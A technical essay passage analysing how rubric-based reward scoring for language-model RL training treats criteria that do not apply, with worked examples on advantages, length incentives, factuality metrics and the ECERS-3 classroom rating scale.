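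That distinction matters for RuACT's remedy, which takes criteria that every response failed, adds them to the prompt, and trains the model towards the resulting behavior. If the grader had marked an inapplicable criterion as failed, the method could teach the model to meet a requirement that doesn't apply. RuACT does this training only when a response written with the added criteria outscores all those written without them, but a grader that credits the irrelevant content could give such a response the highest score.

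The cancellation also depends on the grader treating an inapplicable criterion the same way for every response. Suppose the scorer counts inapplicable criteria as passed, but the grader wrongly marks one as unmet for the best of the four responses. That response's reward falls from 1.000 to 0.833, equal to the next best, and both get an advantage of 0.90. Deciding applicability in one call per prompt prevents this.

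### Steps that bring the difference back

Some algorithms, of which Dr. GRPO is the best known, don't divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies that division as the main difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Without the division, b still cancels but a does not. The best response in the table would get an advantage of 0.375 under dropping and 0.250 under each of the other treatments. Dropping therefore makes advantages 6/4 times as large, or (A + N)/A times in general. If only eight of a prompt's 20 criteria apply, the factor is 2.5.

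Scaling up the signal for every response to one prompt doesn't change which of those responses training favors, but it does make that prompt count more relative to others. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proves more generally that multiplying one group's objective by a positive constant preserves the direction of its gradient, but that using different constants for different groups can change the direction of the summed gradient. If a developer uses a fixed list of criteria and keeps the inapplicable ones in the denominator, meeting one more criterion counts the same on every prompt under Dr. GRPO. If the developer drops the inapplicable criteria, meeting one more counts for more on prompts to which few criteria apply.

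Developers have some reason to use Dr. GRPO with rubrics. Fan and Yoon compared it with GRPO on three families of models and four medical benchmarks, and it scored higher in all 12 comparisons. On the hard subset of HealthBench, it raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 10.56 to 13.28. However, they trained each configuration only once. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss accounts for response length, so the gain may not come from removing the division by the standard deviation. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a smaller gain for a model with about 1 billion parameters trained on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO. The average gain was smaller than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs.

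Clipping can also break the equality, because it affects only rewards outside the permitted range. Suppose all four responses in the example also lose two points for a fault, leaving them with −1, 0, 1 and 2 points on the criteria that apply. Under zero credit or dropping, the scorer clips the lowest reward to 0, so the two weakest responses tie and each get an advantage of −0.90. Counting the two inapplicable criteria as passed adds two points to each response, and a neutral value of one half adds one point. Either keeps every reward at or above 0, so the advantages stay at −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

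Filters remove prompts before advantages are computed. If a developer kept only prompts with a mean reward between 0.2 and 0.7, the example prompt would stay in the training set under three of the treatments but be removed if inapplicable criteria counted as passed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, filter by individual criteria instead. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from the untrained model and kept the prompt only if at least one response got no credit on an essential criterion. This reduced one set of image questions from 38,870 to 9,551. If inapplicable criteria received zero credit, any prompt with an inapplicable essential criterion would pass this filter, even if the model already answered it perfectly.

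Yu and colleagues also set the whole reward to 0 if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or at least 0.5 but below 1 on two or more. If an essential criterion did not apply and received zero credit, every response would get a reward of 0 and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. One inapplicable essential criterion scored at 0.5 would not trigger the rule by itself, but two would (assuming an earlier rescaling step leaves 0.5 unchanged, as it does if its threshold is also 0.5). Counting inapplicable criteria as passed avoids the problem.

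Normalizing over a whole batch of prompts has a similar effect to comparing raw scores across prompts. Suppose the example prompt and another prompt, to which all six criteria apply, each get four responses that meet 1, 2, 3 and 4 criteria. If the algorithm subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the batch, the best response to each prompt gets 1.34 under the three treatments with a fixed denominator. Under dropping, the best response to the example prompt gets 1.58 and the best response to the other gets 1.05.

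If the algorithm subtracts the batch mean as well, even b no longer cancels. When inapplicable criteria count as passed, the batch mean is 0.583. A response that meets two of the four applicable criteria on the example prompt scores 0.667 and gets a positive advantage. A response that meets three of six on the other prompt scores 0.500 and gets a negative advantage, even though both responses met half of their applicable criteria. *GDPO* (2026) has a batch-wide step but avoids this problem because it first normalizes each type of reward within the group.

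Many developers add other terms to the rubric reward. Suppose a response loses 0.20 for being too long, but the extra length lets it meet one more criterion. If inapplicable criteria are dropped, that criterion is worth 0.25 in the example, so the longer response gains 0.05 overall. Under the other treatments, the criterion is worth 0.167, so the longer response loses 0.033 overall. According to *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026), an added term makes no difference if the new reward is a positive linear function of the old one within the group. A length penalty that affects only some responses will usually violate that condition.

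### When the trigger depends on the response

When applicability depends on the response, N differs between responses, so the treatments no longer share one a and b. For example, a group might contain two copies of response X, which recommends neither a medicine nor an exercise, and two copies of response Y, which recommends both and gives one of the two cautions.

| Treatment | Reward of X | Reward of Y | Gap | Advantage of each X | Advantage of each Y |
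|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passed | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.167 | +1 | −1 |
| Drop | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.083 | +1 | −1 |
| Neutral value of one half | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero credit | 0.500 | 0.667 | −0.167 | −1 | +1 |

Giving an inapplicable criterion zero credit instead of counting it as passed reverses the sign of every advantage, so training would push the model in the opposite direction. If the criterion gets a neutral value of one half, the standard deviation is 0 and the formula gives 0/0. Bhattarai and colleagues set the advantage to 0 in this case, so the group contributes no preference between X and Y.

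Dropping produces a gap only half as large as counting as passed, yet the advantages are the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between rewards. The same is true of a larger group with only two distinct rewards. If k of G responses earn the higher reward and the gap is d, the standard deviation is d√(k(G − k))/G. The d then cancels, and each higher-scoring response gets:

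$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

A neutral value slightly off one half therefore produces a full-size advantage. With c at 0.51, X scores 0.670 and Y scores 0.667, and X gets an advantage of +1. With c at 0.49, X gets −1. Without division by the standard deviation, X's advantage would be about +0.002 or −0.002. If a developer sets c from an estimated pass rate, a rounding error can create a full-size preference, at least in a group where nothing else differs.

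The effect is strongest for rare responses. If one X appears in a group with 15 copies of Y, its advantage is √15, or about +3.87, when the criterion is dropped and −3.87 when it gets zero credit. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1), so these are the largest possible magnitudes in a group of 16. If the model only occasionally leaves medicines out, the few responses that do so can be reinforced as strongly as possible under dropping, or discouraged as strongly as possible under zero credit.

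Real groups usually differ in other ways too, which limits the influence of the treatment. Suppose one response of each type now meets all four unconditional criteria and another meets only two. Both responses of type Y still meet one of the two conditional criteria. The advantages become:

| Response | Count as passed | Drop | One half | Zero credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type X, meets all four | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
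| Type X, meets two | −0.45 | −0.96 | −1.00 | −1.34 |
| Type Y, meets all four | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Type Y, meets two | −1.34 | −0.96 | −1.00 | −0.45 |

The better responses now get a positive advantage under every treatment, though the choice of treatment still determines which of them training reinforces more. Since about 60% of criteria were constant throughout RuACT's medical training run, the spread within a typical group came from a minority of the rubric. A conditional criterion that only some responses trigger could supply much of that spread even if its weight were small.

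*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) adds a small reward for each step to an agent's main reward. Where the added reward supplied most of the spread, it dominated the advantages. Their scale was about 7 to 9, with no trend as the added reward's weight varied over a tenfold range, and performance collapsed in every run. The added reward concerned the agent's predictions, not rubric criteria, but the arithmetic is the same, so reducing a conditional criterion's weight will not reliably reduce its influence in groups where it is the main source of differences in reward.

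### Masking one criterion at a time

The problem described so far arises because the scorer adds up the criteria before it normalizes. It could instead normalize each criterion separately within the group and then add up the results, as GDPO does with separate rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, shows that responses with equal total rewards can then get different advantages, so a neutral value of one half no longer guarantees a tie between X and Y.

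Suppose the group contains one X, one Y and two copies of a response Z, which recommends a medicine and an exercise and gives both cautions. All four responses meet the same three unconditional criteria, so their scores differ only on the conditional ones. The table shows each response's summed normalized scores, first with inapplicable entries set to a neutral value of one half and then with them masked. Masking leaves these entries out of the mean and standard deviation and gives them an advantage of 0.

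| Response | Dose limit | When to stop | Sum with one half | Sum with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | not applicable | not applicable | −2.03 | 0 |
| Y | met | unmet | −0.93 | −1.41 |
| Each Z | met | met | +1.48 | +0.71 |

When criteria that do not apply are scored 0.5, X falls below Y, although both total four points. Most of X's loss comes from the dose limit, where its 0.5 is far below the norm because the other three responses all score 1. Masking that criterion removes the loss. Y still gets a negative advantage because it omitted a caution that both copies of Z gave.

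Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, use this kind of masking in a method that groups criteria into broader capabilities. They compute each criterion's mean and standard deviation from its valid entries only, and invalid entries contribute 0. Each criterion's weight within its capability is fixed, so the others gain no weight when one is inactive. With eight responses per group, a criterion contributes nothing for any response if it has fewer than six valid entries or if their spread is too small.

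In their paper, "valid" means that the grader returned a usable judgment. The training procedure has no verdict for a criterion whose trigger is absent, and the only explicit decision about applicability is whether a broad capability matches a question. Their evaluations count missing judgments as zero on one benchmark and omit them on another. Using the same masking for "does not apply" therefore extends the method.

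In that extension, a masked entry behaves as if the response had scored the group's mean on the criterion. If the valid entries have a mean of μ, filling a gap with μ leaves the mean unchanged and gives that response a deviation of 0. The one difference is that filled-in entries would reduce the standard deviation if the algorithm counted them. With six valid entries out of eight, this would make the other responses' advantages about 15% larger than under masking.

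Masking thus resembles assigning a neutral value equal to the criterion's pass rate, except that this rate comes only from the current group and so updates automatically during training.

If every response that triggers the criterion gets the same verdict, masking gives no signal. In the group with two copies of X and two of Y, every advantage is 0 if all four responses meet the same three unconditional criteria, even if both copies of Y omit both cautions. Masking can teach a model to recommend medicines more carefully when some responses are careful and others are not, but it cannot teach the model to stop recommending them when no response is careful.

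The minimum number of valid entries also needs adjusting. Requiring six out of eight is reasonable when missing judgments are rare accidents. But only seven of the 16 responses in the earlier group recommended a medicine, and the same rule would require 12. The dose-limit criterion would then be inactive, even though three of the seven responses met it and four did not. A lower minimum keeps that information, but it also allows larger swings when only two or three responses trigger the criterion.

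Dropping an inapplicable criterion makes every remaining criterion count for more. Keeping the weights fixed avoids this. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, takes a middle approach. Of its 129 criteria, 36 are conditional, and it excludes those that do not apply to a task. It redistributes their weight only within the same category, so excluding a formatting criterion does not make accuracy count for more. Each category has at least one criterion that always applies.

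*PAPO* (2026) scores the quality of the reasoning only when the final answer is correct, so its missing entries do reflect a condition on the response. It normalizes those scores over the correct responses alone and uses a separate advantage to reward correctness. Separate scores would also suit the dose limit. Masking could be used to score how well a response handles a medicine, while another criterion scored whether recommending one was a good idea.

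In standard training software such as Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, a reward function can return None when it does not apply to a sample. According to TRL's documentation, *grpo trainer*, the trainer ignores these values and sums only the valid rewards. This resembles masking, but the trainer does not divide the sum by the credit available. That is harmless for the intended use, such as skipping a math reward on prompts that aren't about math, because the whole group skips it. But if a developer wrote the dose-limit criterion as its own reward function and returned None for a warm bath, the effect would be the same as giving zero credit.

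### What training experiments have compared

No published experiment appears to vary only the treatment of inapplicable criteria when training a model, though several come close. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with different formulas for turning criterion verdicts into a reward. On 500 questions about the heart, the models trained with two of the formulas reached accuracies of 0.502 and 0.498, up from 0.362 before training. The difference between the two is well within the sampling error of about ±0.04. Neither formula had a special rule for criteria that did not apply.

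Gunjal and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on altered rubrics. The model trained without pitfall criteria scored 37.2% on a HealthBench test, and they found that including pitfalls or weights made little difference. This suggests that some changes to a rubric's arithmetic have small effects, but removing a criterion for all responses differs from excusing only some responses from it.

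*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria from the reward during training so that the model cannot rely on exploiting any one of them. In its comparison, this worked better than a method that adjusts the weights. It chooses which criteria to hide without regard to whether they apply, so the result supports training on part of a rubric but not any particular way of handling criteria that do not apply. Huang and colleagues' method scored 71.92 on a test of research questions, against 69.37 for a simpler method that averaged only the active criteria. But their method also guided the model towards its weak areas and adjusted the credit for them, and no comparison isolates the effect of the masking or the fixed weights.

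A direct test would need criteria whose triggers depend on the response. If the triggers depended only on the prompt, the algebra implies that standard GRPO would train the model identically under all four treatments, apart from the exceptions above. The test would also need several runs per treatment, since differences between runs can be as large as the effect of changing the algorithm. Besides the final score, it should report how often the model triggers each criterion, which cannot be worked out from the reward alone.

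## Which choice favours short responses and which favours long ones

When the response determines which criteria apply, each recommendation it makes can add another criterion. Whether an extra recommendation raises the expected score depends on how likely the model is to meet that criterion and on what the scorer would give if the criterion did not apply. Longer responses usually contain more recommendations, so how the scorer treats criteria that do not apply can also push a model towards longer or shorter answers.

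### The break-even rate

Suppose a rubric has T equally weighted criteria, and the model could add a recommendation to its response that makes one more criterion apply. The response would meet that criterion with probability q. If the scorer keeps inapplicable criteria in the denominator and gives each a credit of c, the criterion earns c without the recommendation and q on average with it, so adding the recommendation changes the expected score by (q − c)/T. Here c is 1 if inapplicable criteria count as passed and 0 if they get no credit.

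Under dropping, the new criterion enters both the numerator and the denominator:

$$\frac{S+q}{A+1} - \frac{S}{A} = \frac{q - S/A}{A+1}$$

This is positive only if q is higher than S/A, the response's current average. The break-even rate is the value of q at which the change is zero.

| Treatment | Change in expected score | Triggering pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Count as passed | (q − 1)/T | q exceeds 1, so never |
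| Drop | (q − S/A)/(A + 1) | q exceeds the current average, S/A |
| Neutral value | (q − c)/T | q exceeds c |
| Zero credit | q/T | q exceeds 0, so nearly always |

Unequal weights change the size of the gain or loss but not the rule. When inapplicable criteria are dropped, the threshold is the current weighted average, and the weight of the new criterion does not affect it.

Dropping is the only treatment whose threshold depends on the rest of the response. With q at 0.7, another recommendation raises the score of a response that averages 0.5 and lowers the score of one that averages 0.8. As a model gets better at the unconditional criteria during training, its threshold rises, and recommendations that used to raise its score no longer do.

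Dropping criteria that do not apply also favors the subjects a model already handles well. If a response averages 0.8 on four criteria and could trigger three more, with pass rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, triggering the first raises its expected score to 0.830 and adding the second raises it to 0.842. Adding the third would lower it to 0.821, so the expected score is highest when the response triggers only the first two.

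A conditional penalty has a break-even rate of 1, because a response that never triggers it loses nothing. Lv and colleagues multiply every conditional criterion by the probability that its trigger holds, so the break-even rate is 0 for rewards and 1 for penalties. Their method therefore encourages recommendations that could earn points and discourages those that could only lose them, unless the criterion for the trigger has its own weight.

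### Nine criteria, five of them conditional

The differences are easier to see in a larger rubric with four unconditional criteria, on which the model averages 0.8, and five conditional ones, each of which the model meets with probability 0.7 when it is triggered. The table shows the expected score for different numbers of triggered criteria.

| Treatment | None triggered | One | Three | All five |
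|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passed | 0.911 | 0.878 | 0.811 | 0.744 |
| Drop | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.757 | 0.744 |
| Neutral value of one half | 0.633 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.744 |
| Zero credit | 0.356 | 0.433 | 0.589 | 0.744 |

If the response triggers all five, every treatment gives (3.2 + 3.5)/9, or 0.744, because every criterion applies. Counting criteria that do not apply as passed favours the response that triggers none by 0.167, and dropping them favours it by 0.056. A neutral value of one half favours the response that triggers all five by 0.111, and zero credit favours it by 0.389.

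Whether triggering more conditional criteria raises the score depends on the pass rate as well as the treatment. If the model met each conditional criterion with probability 0.9, triggering all five would score 0.856. That is more than the 0.800 for triggering none if inapplicable criteria are dropped, but less than the 0.911 if they are counted as passed. At a rate of 0.4, triggering all five would score 0.578, which is higher than triggering none only if inapplicable criteria get zero credit. Under that treatment, a model that usually omits the dose limit would earn more by recommending medicines than by leaving them out.

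### From triggered criteria to length

These results apply to length only if longer responses trigger more criteria. They often do, because longer responses tend to make more claims and suggestions, each of which can trigger a criterion. In that case, counting inapplicable criteria as passed favours short responses, and giving them zero credit favours long ones. Dropping inapplicable criteria favours short responses from a model whose conditional pass rate is below its average, and giving them a neutral value c favours short responses when that rate is below c.

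But extra words may not trigger any more criteria. In the sore-back rubric, a response that spends 300 words on how muscles recover and then suggests a warm bath triggers neither conditional criterion. "Take ibuprofen and stretch" triggers both in four words and meets neither. Ryu and colleagues split 40 responses from an untrained model into 723 units, each roughly a sentence, and classed 51% as unnecessary for meeting the rubric. They could delete about 40% of the units, starting with the unnecessary ones, with almost no loss of rubric coverage.

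Some criteria apply only when a response leaves something out, so adding content can remove a requirement. For example, "If the response does not refer the user to a doctor, it explains why" no longer applies once the response includes a referral.

A response that triggers a criterion also needs words to meet it. Response Y could add a sentence on when to stop stretching, which would raise its score from 4/6 to 5/6 under all four treatments. Counting inapplicable criteria as passed gives a model a reason not to mention the stretch, but also a reason to write more once it has mentioned it. Unconditional criteria that ask for content also reward extra words, however the scorer treats inapplicable ones.

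### How much responses grow in training

Most published measurements of length concern this last effect. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, with rubrics dominated by presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something. With a strong grader, the average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The researchers measured how the share of criteria met varied with response length for 500 prompts across eight checkpoints, subtracting each prompt's average so that differences in difficulty did not distort the comparison. The correlation with length was 0.525 for presence-based criteria and −0.005 for absence-based criteria. They also counted factual claims on 200 of the prompts. Responses that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims in total (correlation 0.439) and more incorrect ones (0.204), but not a higher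 share of incorrect claims (−0.008).

These correlations do not prove that the criteria caused the growth, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither drives the other. The grader also affected length. Medical responses became 4.1 times as long with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, compared with 2.8 times with the stronger grader. On HealthBench, where presence-based criteria carry less of the weight, responses became 1.7 times as long. However, the model had trained on the other rubrics, so this result does not show what training on a more balanced rubric would do.

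The longer answers were not better overall. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness fell by 2.91. Some of the judges' preference for shorter answers came from their instructions, which listed conciseness as one of five qualities to rate, but the instructions do not explain the drop in factual correctness.

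Ryu and colleagues went further and changed the reward. They trained the same model on the same collection of medical rubrics, with 16 responses per prompt, and compared several rewards on 1,391 test prompts. Their own reward, FORK, combines rubric coverage with precision, the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. GPT-5.4 graded the results. Lengths are apparently in characters, and the win rate is against the untrained model.

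| Reward used in training | Coverage | Precision | Length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | n/a |
| Weighted rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with more weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Coverage, plus general criteria on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference of a judge | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
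| FORK, with coverage and precision weighted equally | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Training on coverage alone made responses almost four times as long and nearly halved their precision. FORK won 68.0% of comparisons, while the ordinary coverage reward won only 3.1%. The 10.6% that the abstract compares with FORK's result is for a variant that adds new criteria during training. On science prompts, the ordinary coverage reward increased length from 2,673 to 4,453, while FORK increased it to 3,038.

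*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers more direct evidence that a weighted sum rewards additions, because it edits responses and measures the reward before any training. Across 300 prompts per domain, adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and 10.8 in science. Paraphrasing the clinical answers changed the reward by only about one point. After the model was trained on the weighted sum, its medical answers were four times as long.

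These three studies show how strongly a rubric dominated by presence-based criteria can reward length. None of them separates criteria that applied from criteria that did not, so they don't show how much of the growth came from triggered conditions.

Lv and colleagues study conditional criteria but measure quality, not length. In one comparison, they wrote each criterion's conditions into its text and kept the plain weighted sum. This raised the average score over three benchmarks and two models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for their full method. The conditions included prerequisites as well as triggers, so the gain can't be attributed to the handling of inapplicable criteria alone.

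### The same problem in factuality scoring

Researchers who measure the accuracy of long answers met this problem a few years earlier, with claims in place of criteria. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for biographies, split each one into short statements with a single piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. A response's score is the number of supported statements divided by the number of statements it makes:

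$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims made}}$$

A claim the model never makes is left out of both the count of supported claims and the total, just as a dropped criterion is left out of both the points earned and the points available. The same break-even rule therefore applies, and one more claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported exceeds the response's current score. Min and colleagues found that claims later in a biography were less accurate for all three models they examined, so stopping early would tend to raise the score. They acknowledge that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer too often.

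The paper's formula has no correction for this, but the released software does. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a setting called gamma lowers the score of any answer with fewer than a given number of facts, 10 by default. The penalty discourages very short answers but doesn't affect the choice between 20 facts and 40.

FActScore's published scores imply that claims irrelevant to the prompt earn nothing but still count in the denominator. The annotation procedure sounds more like dropping them, since it describes them as facts to remove from the biography without checking. For InstructGPT, 42.3% of facts were supported, 43.2% were unsupported and 14.0% were irrelevant, with the remaining 0.5% representing prompts it declined to answer. The published score of 42.5% equals 42.3/99.5, so the denominator includes the irrelevant facts.

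The same calculation reproduces the other two scores, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. Excluding the irrelevant facts would have raised the three scores to roughly 50%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI would have gained the most, partly because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Zero credit is easier to defend here than for a conditional criterion, because the model did write the irrelevant sentence and the reader has to read it.

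SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024. It checks claims with a search engine, leaves irrelevant ones out of the count, and adds a target for the number of supported claims, K. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the resulting score, F1@K, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with recall based on the length people prefer. If an answer makes S supported claims and U unsupported ones, its precision is S/(S + U), and its recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1. Until the answer reaches the target, the score simplifies to:

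$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{S + U + K}$$

This lowers the break-even rate. While the answer has fewer than K supported claims, adding another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported exceeds S/(S + U + K), which is half the current score. Since the score is at most 1, any claim with at least an even chance of being supported is worth adding. Once the answer has K supported claims, recall cannot rise further, and the threshold returns to the current precision.

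The choice of K can determine which of two answers scores higher. For example, a short answer might have 10 claims, all supported, while a long one has 80 claims, 64 of them supported.

| Score | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported share | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| F1@10 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| F1@64 | 0.270 | 0.889 |
| F1@178 | 0.106 | 0.496 |

*HalluLens* reports scores for real models at the last two targets. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, which implies about 39 supported claims per answer. *FactAlign* (2024) set K at 100 and added to each prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible. A high target makes sense for that kind of prompt, but it would penalize a good answer to someone who wanted one fact.

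Later work has kept both approaches. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaces FActScore's commercial models with open ones but still divides by the number of claims made, and notes that the result does not measure recall. Other researchers have used claim counts as training rewards. Ryu and colleagues describe a method by Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) that trains models to write clinical notes by rewarding precision against the doctor's conversation with the patient and recall of the claims in it. The source then determines how much the note should contain, as the rubric does in FORK, so nobody has to choose K.

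### Remedies

One possible remedy for dropping, based on the factuality scores, is to require a minimum amount of content. A scorer could divide by A or by a set minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum of seven in the nine-criterion example, a response that triggers no conditional criteria would score 3.2/7, or 0.457. Triggering three would give 0.757, and triggering all five would give 0.744. The score is highest when a response triggers just enough conditional criteria to reach the minimum. Below the minimum, however, missing criteria count as zeros, so adding a careless recommendation does not lower the score.

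A more precise way to ask for content is to write it into the rubric. If the designer wants most responses to recommend a medicine, an unconditional criterion can say so with weight v, while the dose-limit criterion has weight w and counts as passed when no medicine appears. Recommending one then earns v and loses w(1 − q) on average, so it pays if:

$$q > 1 - \frac{v}{w}$$

If v is one fifth of w, the model gains from recommending a medicine only if it states the dose limit more than 80% of the time. Giving the dose-limit criterion a neutral value of 0.8 would set the same threshold. But using v makes the preference visible in the rubric, and the rubric's author can leave v out for prompts where a medicine would be a bad idea.

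A length penalty is easier to add but harder to set at the right size. In the nine-criterion example under zero credit, each new recommendation raises the expected score by 0.7/9, or 0.078, while a useful caution that meets a criterion that already applies adds 1/9, or 0.111. If each takes 50 words, a penalty of 0.10 per 50 words would discourage the extra recommendations but not the cautions. A penalty of 0.12 would discourage both, and one of 0.05 would discourage neither. The penalty therefore has to fall between 0.078 and 0.111, and real sentences vary too much in length and value for a developer to rely on so narrow a range. If inapplicable criteria count as passed, the scoring already favours saying less, and a length penalty strengthens that effect.

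Shortening answers does not necessarily improve them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a run in which halving the response limit made medical answers 42% shorter. Their score on criteria written by physicians was only 1.1 points higher than without the change, and still about half the untrained model's, because the answers still left out important content. A well-tuned length penalty might have done somewhat better, since it is less crude than a hard limit.

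FORK's results are more encouraging because its grader judges each sentence by what it contributes. Telling the grader in general terms that every part of a response should be necessary reduced length only from 9,195 to 8,457, whereas FORK reduced it to 3,533. A version of FORK with slightly more weight on coverage matched the standard reward's coverage of 35.8% with responses less than half as long. FORK takes more work than counting words, because the grader must match sentences with criteria and check each one for errors. It also depends on the rubric to define what is necessary. If no criterion involves medicine, a sensible sentence recommending ibuprofen could count as unnecessary.

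The most direct remedy for inapplicable criteria is to decide from the prompt alone which criteria apply, as InvisibleBench does with its scenarios. A model then cannot raise its score by avoiding or adding content that would make a criterion apply. *Rubric Dropout* follows a similar principle when it hides criteria at random. It hides the same criteria for every response to a prompt, because scores based on different lists would not be comparable.

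For the sore-back question, the rubric's author would have to decide in advance whether a good answer recommends a medicine. If it does, the criterion becomes "recommends a suitable medicine and states its dose limit", which applies to every response. If it doesn't, the author can remove the criterion, but then a response that recommends ibuprofen without a limit loses no points. Keeping a penalty for that specific fault fixes this but also brings back a break-even rate of 1, which is acceptable where silence is safer than careless advice.

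Correcting how inapplicable criteria are scored leaves the larger incentive for long responses in place, because criteria that check whether content is present reward additions on any fixed list. Developers can tell the two effects apart by recording average length, the number of conditional criteria triggered per response, and the pass rate among those triggered at each checkpoint. If length rises while the number triggered stays flat, changing the treatment of inapplicable criteria is unlikely to help, and a precision term is the better option. If the number triggered rises while their pass rate stays low, the model is probably earning credit for recommendations it handles badly, and a higher value of c would discourage them.

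## How educational assessment treats items that do not apply

Teachers and examiners use every treatment described so far, sometimes within one instrument. The Early Childhood Environment Rating Scale (ECERS), a checklist for observing preschool classrooms, specifies in advance which items an observer may mark as not applicable. In gradebooks and clinical assessments, the person giving the mark usually decides, and large tests have fixed rules for different kinds of blank answer.

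### The authors decide where NA is possible

The third edition, ECERS-3, has 35 items in six subscales. An observer spends three hours in a classroom and rates each item from 1 (inadequate) to 7 (excellent). The observer bases these ratings on yes/no statements called indicators (FPG Child Development Institute, *Development of the ECERS-3™*).

The score sheet in *Early Childhood Environment Rating Scale*, by Harms, Clifford and Cryer, has an NA box beside some indicators and three whole items. One of those items covers the use of technology, which a classroom may not have. The indicators for staff–child interaction have no NA box, so an observer who sees staff ignore the children must still answer yes or no.

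The observer adds up the ratings in a subscale and divides by the "Number of Items scored", so an NA item is excluded from both the numerator and the denominator. *ECERS-3 101*, a training packet from the Environment Rating Scales Institute (ERSI), includes an exercise in which the technology item is NA and the other 34 ratings add up to 151. The table compares the official rule with three alternatives.

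| Treatment of the technology item | Learning Activities subscale | Whole scale |
|---|---|---|
| Drop (the official rule) | 35/10 = 3.50 | 151/34 = 4.44 |
| Give the highest rating, 7 | 42/11 = 3.82 | 158/35 = 4.51 |
| Give the middle rating, 4 | 39/11 = 3.55 | 155/35 = 4.43 |
| Give the lowest rating, 1 | 36/11 = 3.27 | 152/35 = 4.34 |

Because the scale starts at 1, a rating of 1 earns zero credit. A program that entered 0 for NA would produce an average of 4.31, so having no technology would lower a classroom's average more than using technology badly.

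The same rule applies within each item, where the observer ignores NA indicators when working out the rating. A classroom reaches a level if it meets every applicable indicator there, and gets the rating halfway to that level if it meets at least half of them. Suppose a classroom has reached level 3, and level 5 has four indicators, one of them NA. If it meets the other three, it gets a 5, whether the NA is ignored or counted as passed. If it meets only one of the three, it stays at 3 because it has met less than half. Counting the NA as passed would make that two out of four and raise the rating to 4.

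Language model graders often have more freedom than an ECERS observer to mark a criterion as not applicable. Autorubric, for example, adds an NA option by default. A rubric author could follow ECERS and record, for each criterion, whether the grader may return "not applicable" and under what condition. The grader could still return the verdict wrongly on criteria that allow it, but not on any others.

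Observers can still disagree about NA where the scale permits it. The FPG Child Development Institute reports a field test of ITERS-3, the companion scale for infants and toddlers, in which pairs of assessors observed 53 classrooms. They agreed on 86.9% of the indicators but gave exactly the same item rating only 60.6% of the time. Six of the 33 items could be NA, and an assessor who marked an item NA also marked all its indicators NA. The test version had 476 indicators, or about 14 per item, so one decision about NA could create about 14 agreements or disagreements. The published figures do not show how often assessors agreed on NA.

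### When nothing happens during the visit

*Additional Notes for Clarification for the ECERS-3* (2021), published by Wisconsin's Department of Children and Families, counts some indicators as passed, rather than NA, when the observer sees no problem. In the item on spaces for privacy, one indicator gets a "yes" if the observer sees no problems as children use the spaces. Another gets a "yes" if the observer sees no issues about having to share materials there.

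The result is much worse if the observer sees no meal. Under a 2025 update from Clayton Early Learning, the observer marks the first indicator at level 1 "yes", which records a fault, and marks all other indicators on nutrition, interactions and schedule "no". Under Wisconsin DCF's notes for the infant and toddler scale, the observer records two faults in the same situation. This is harsher than leaving out the meal item, but the scale's standard is that children who are awake eat every two to three hours, so three hours without food is evidence of poor care.

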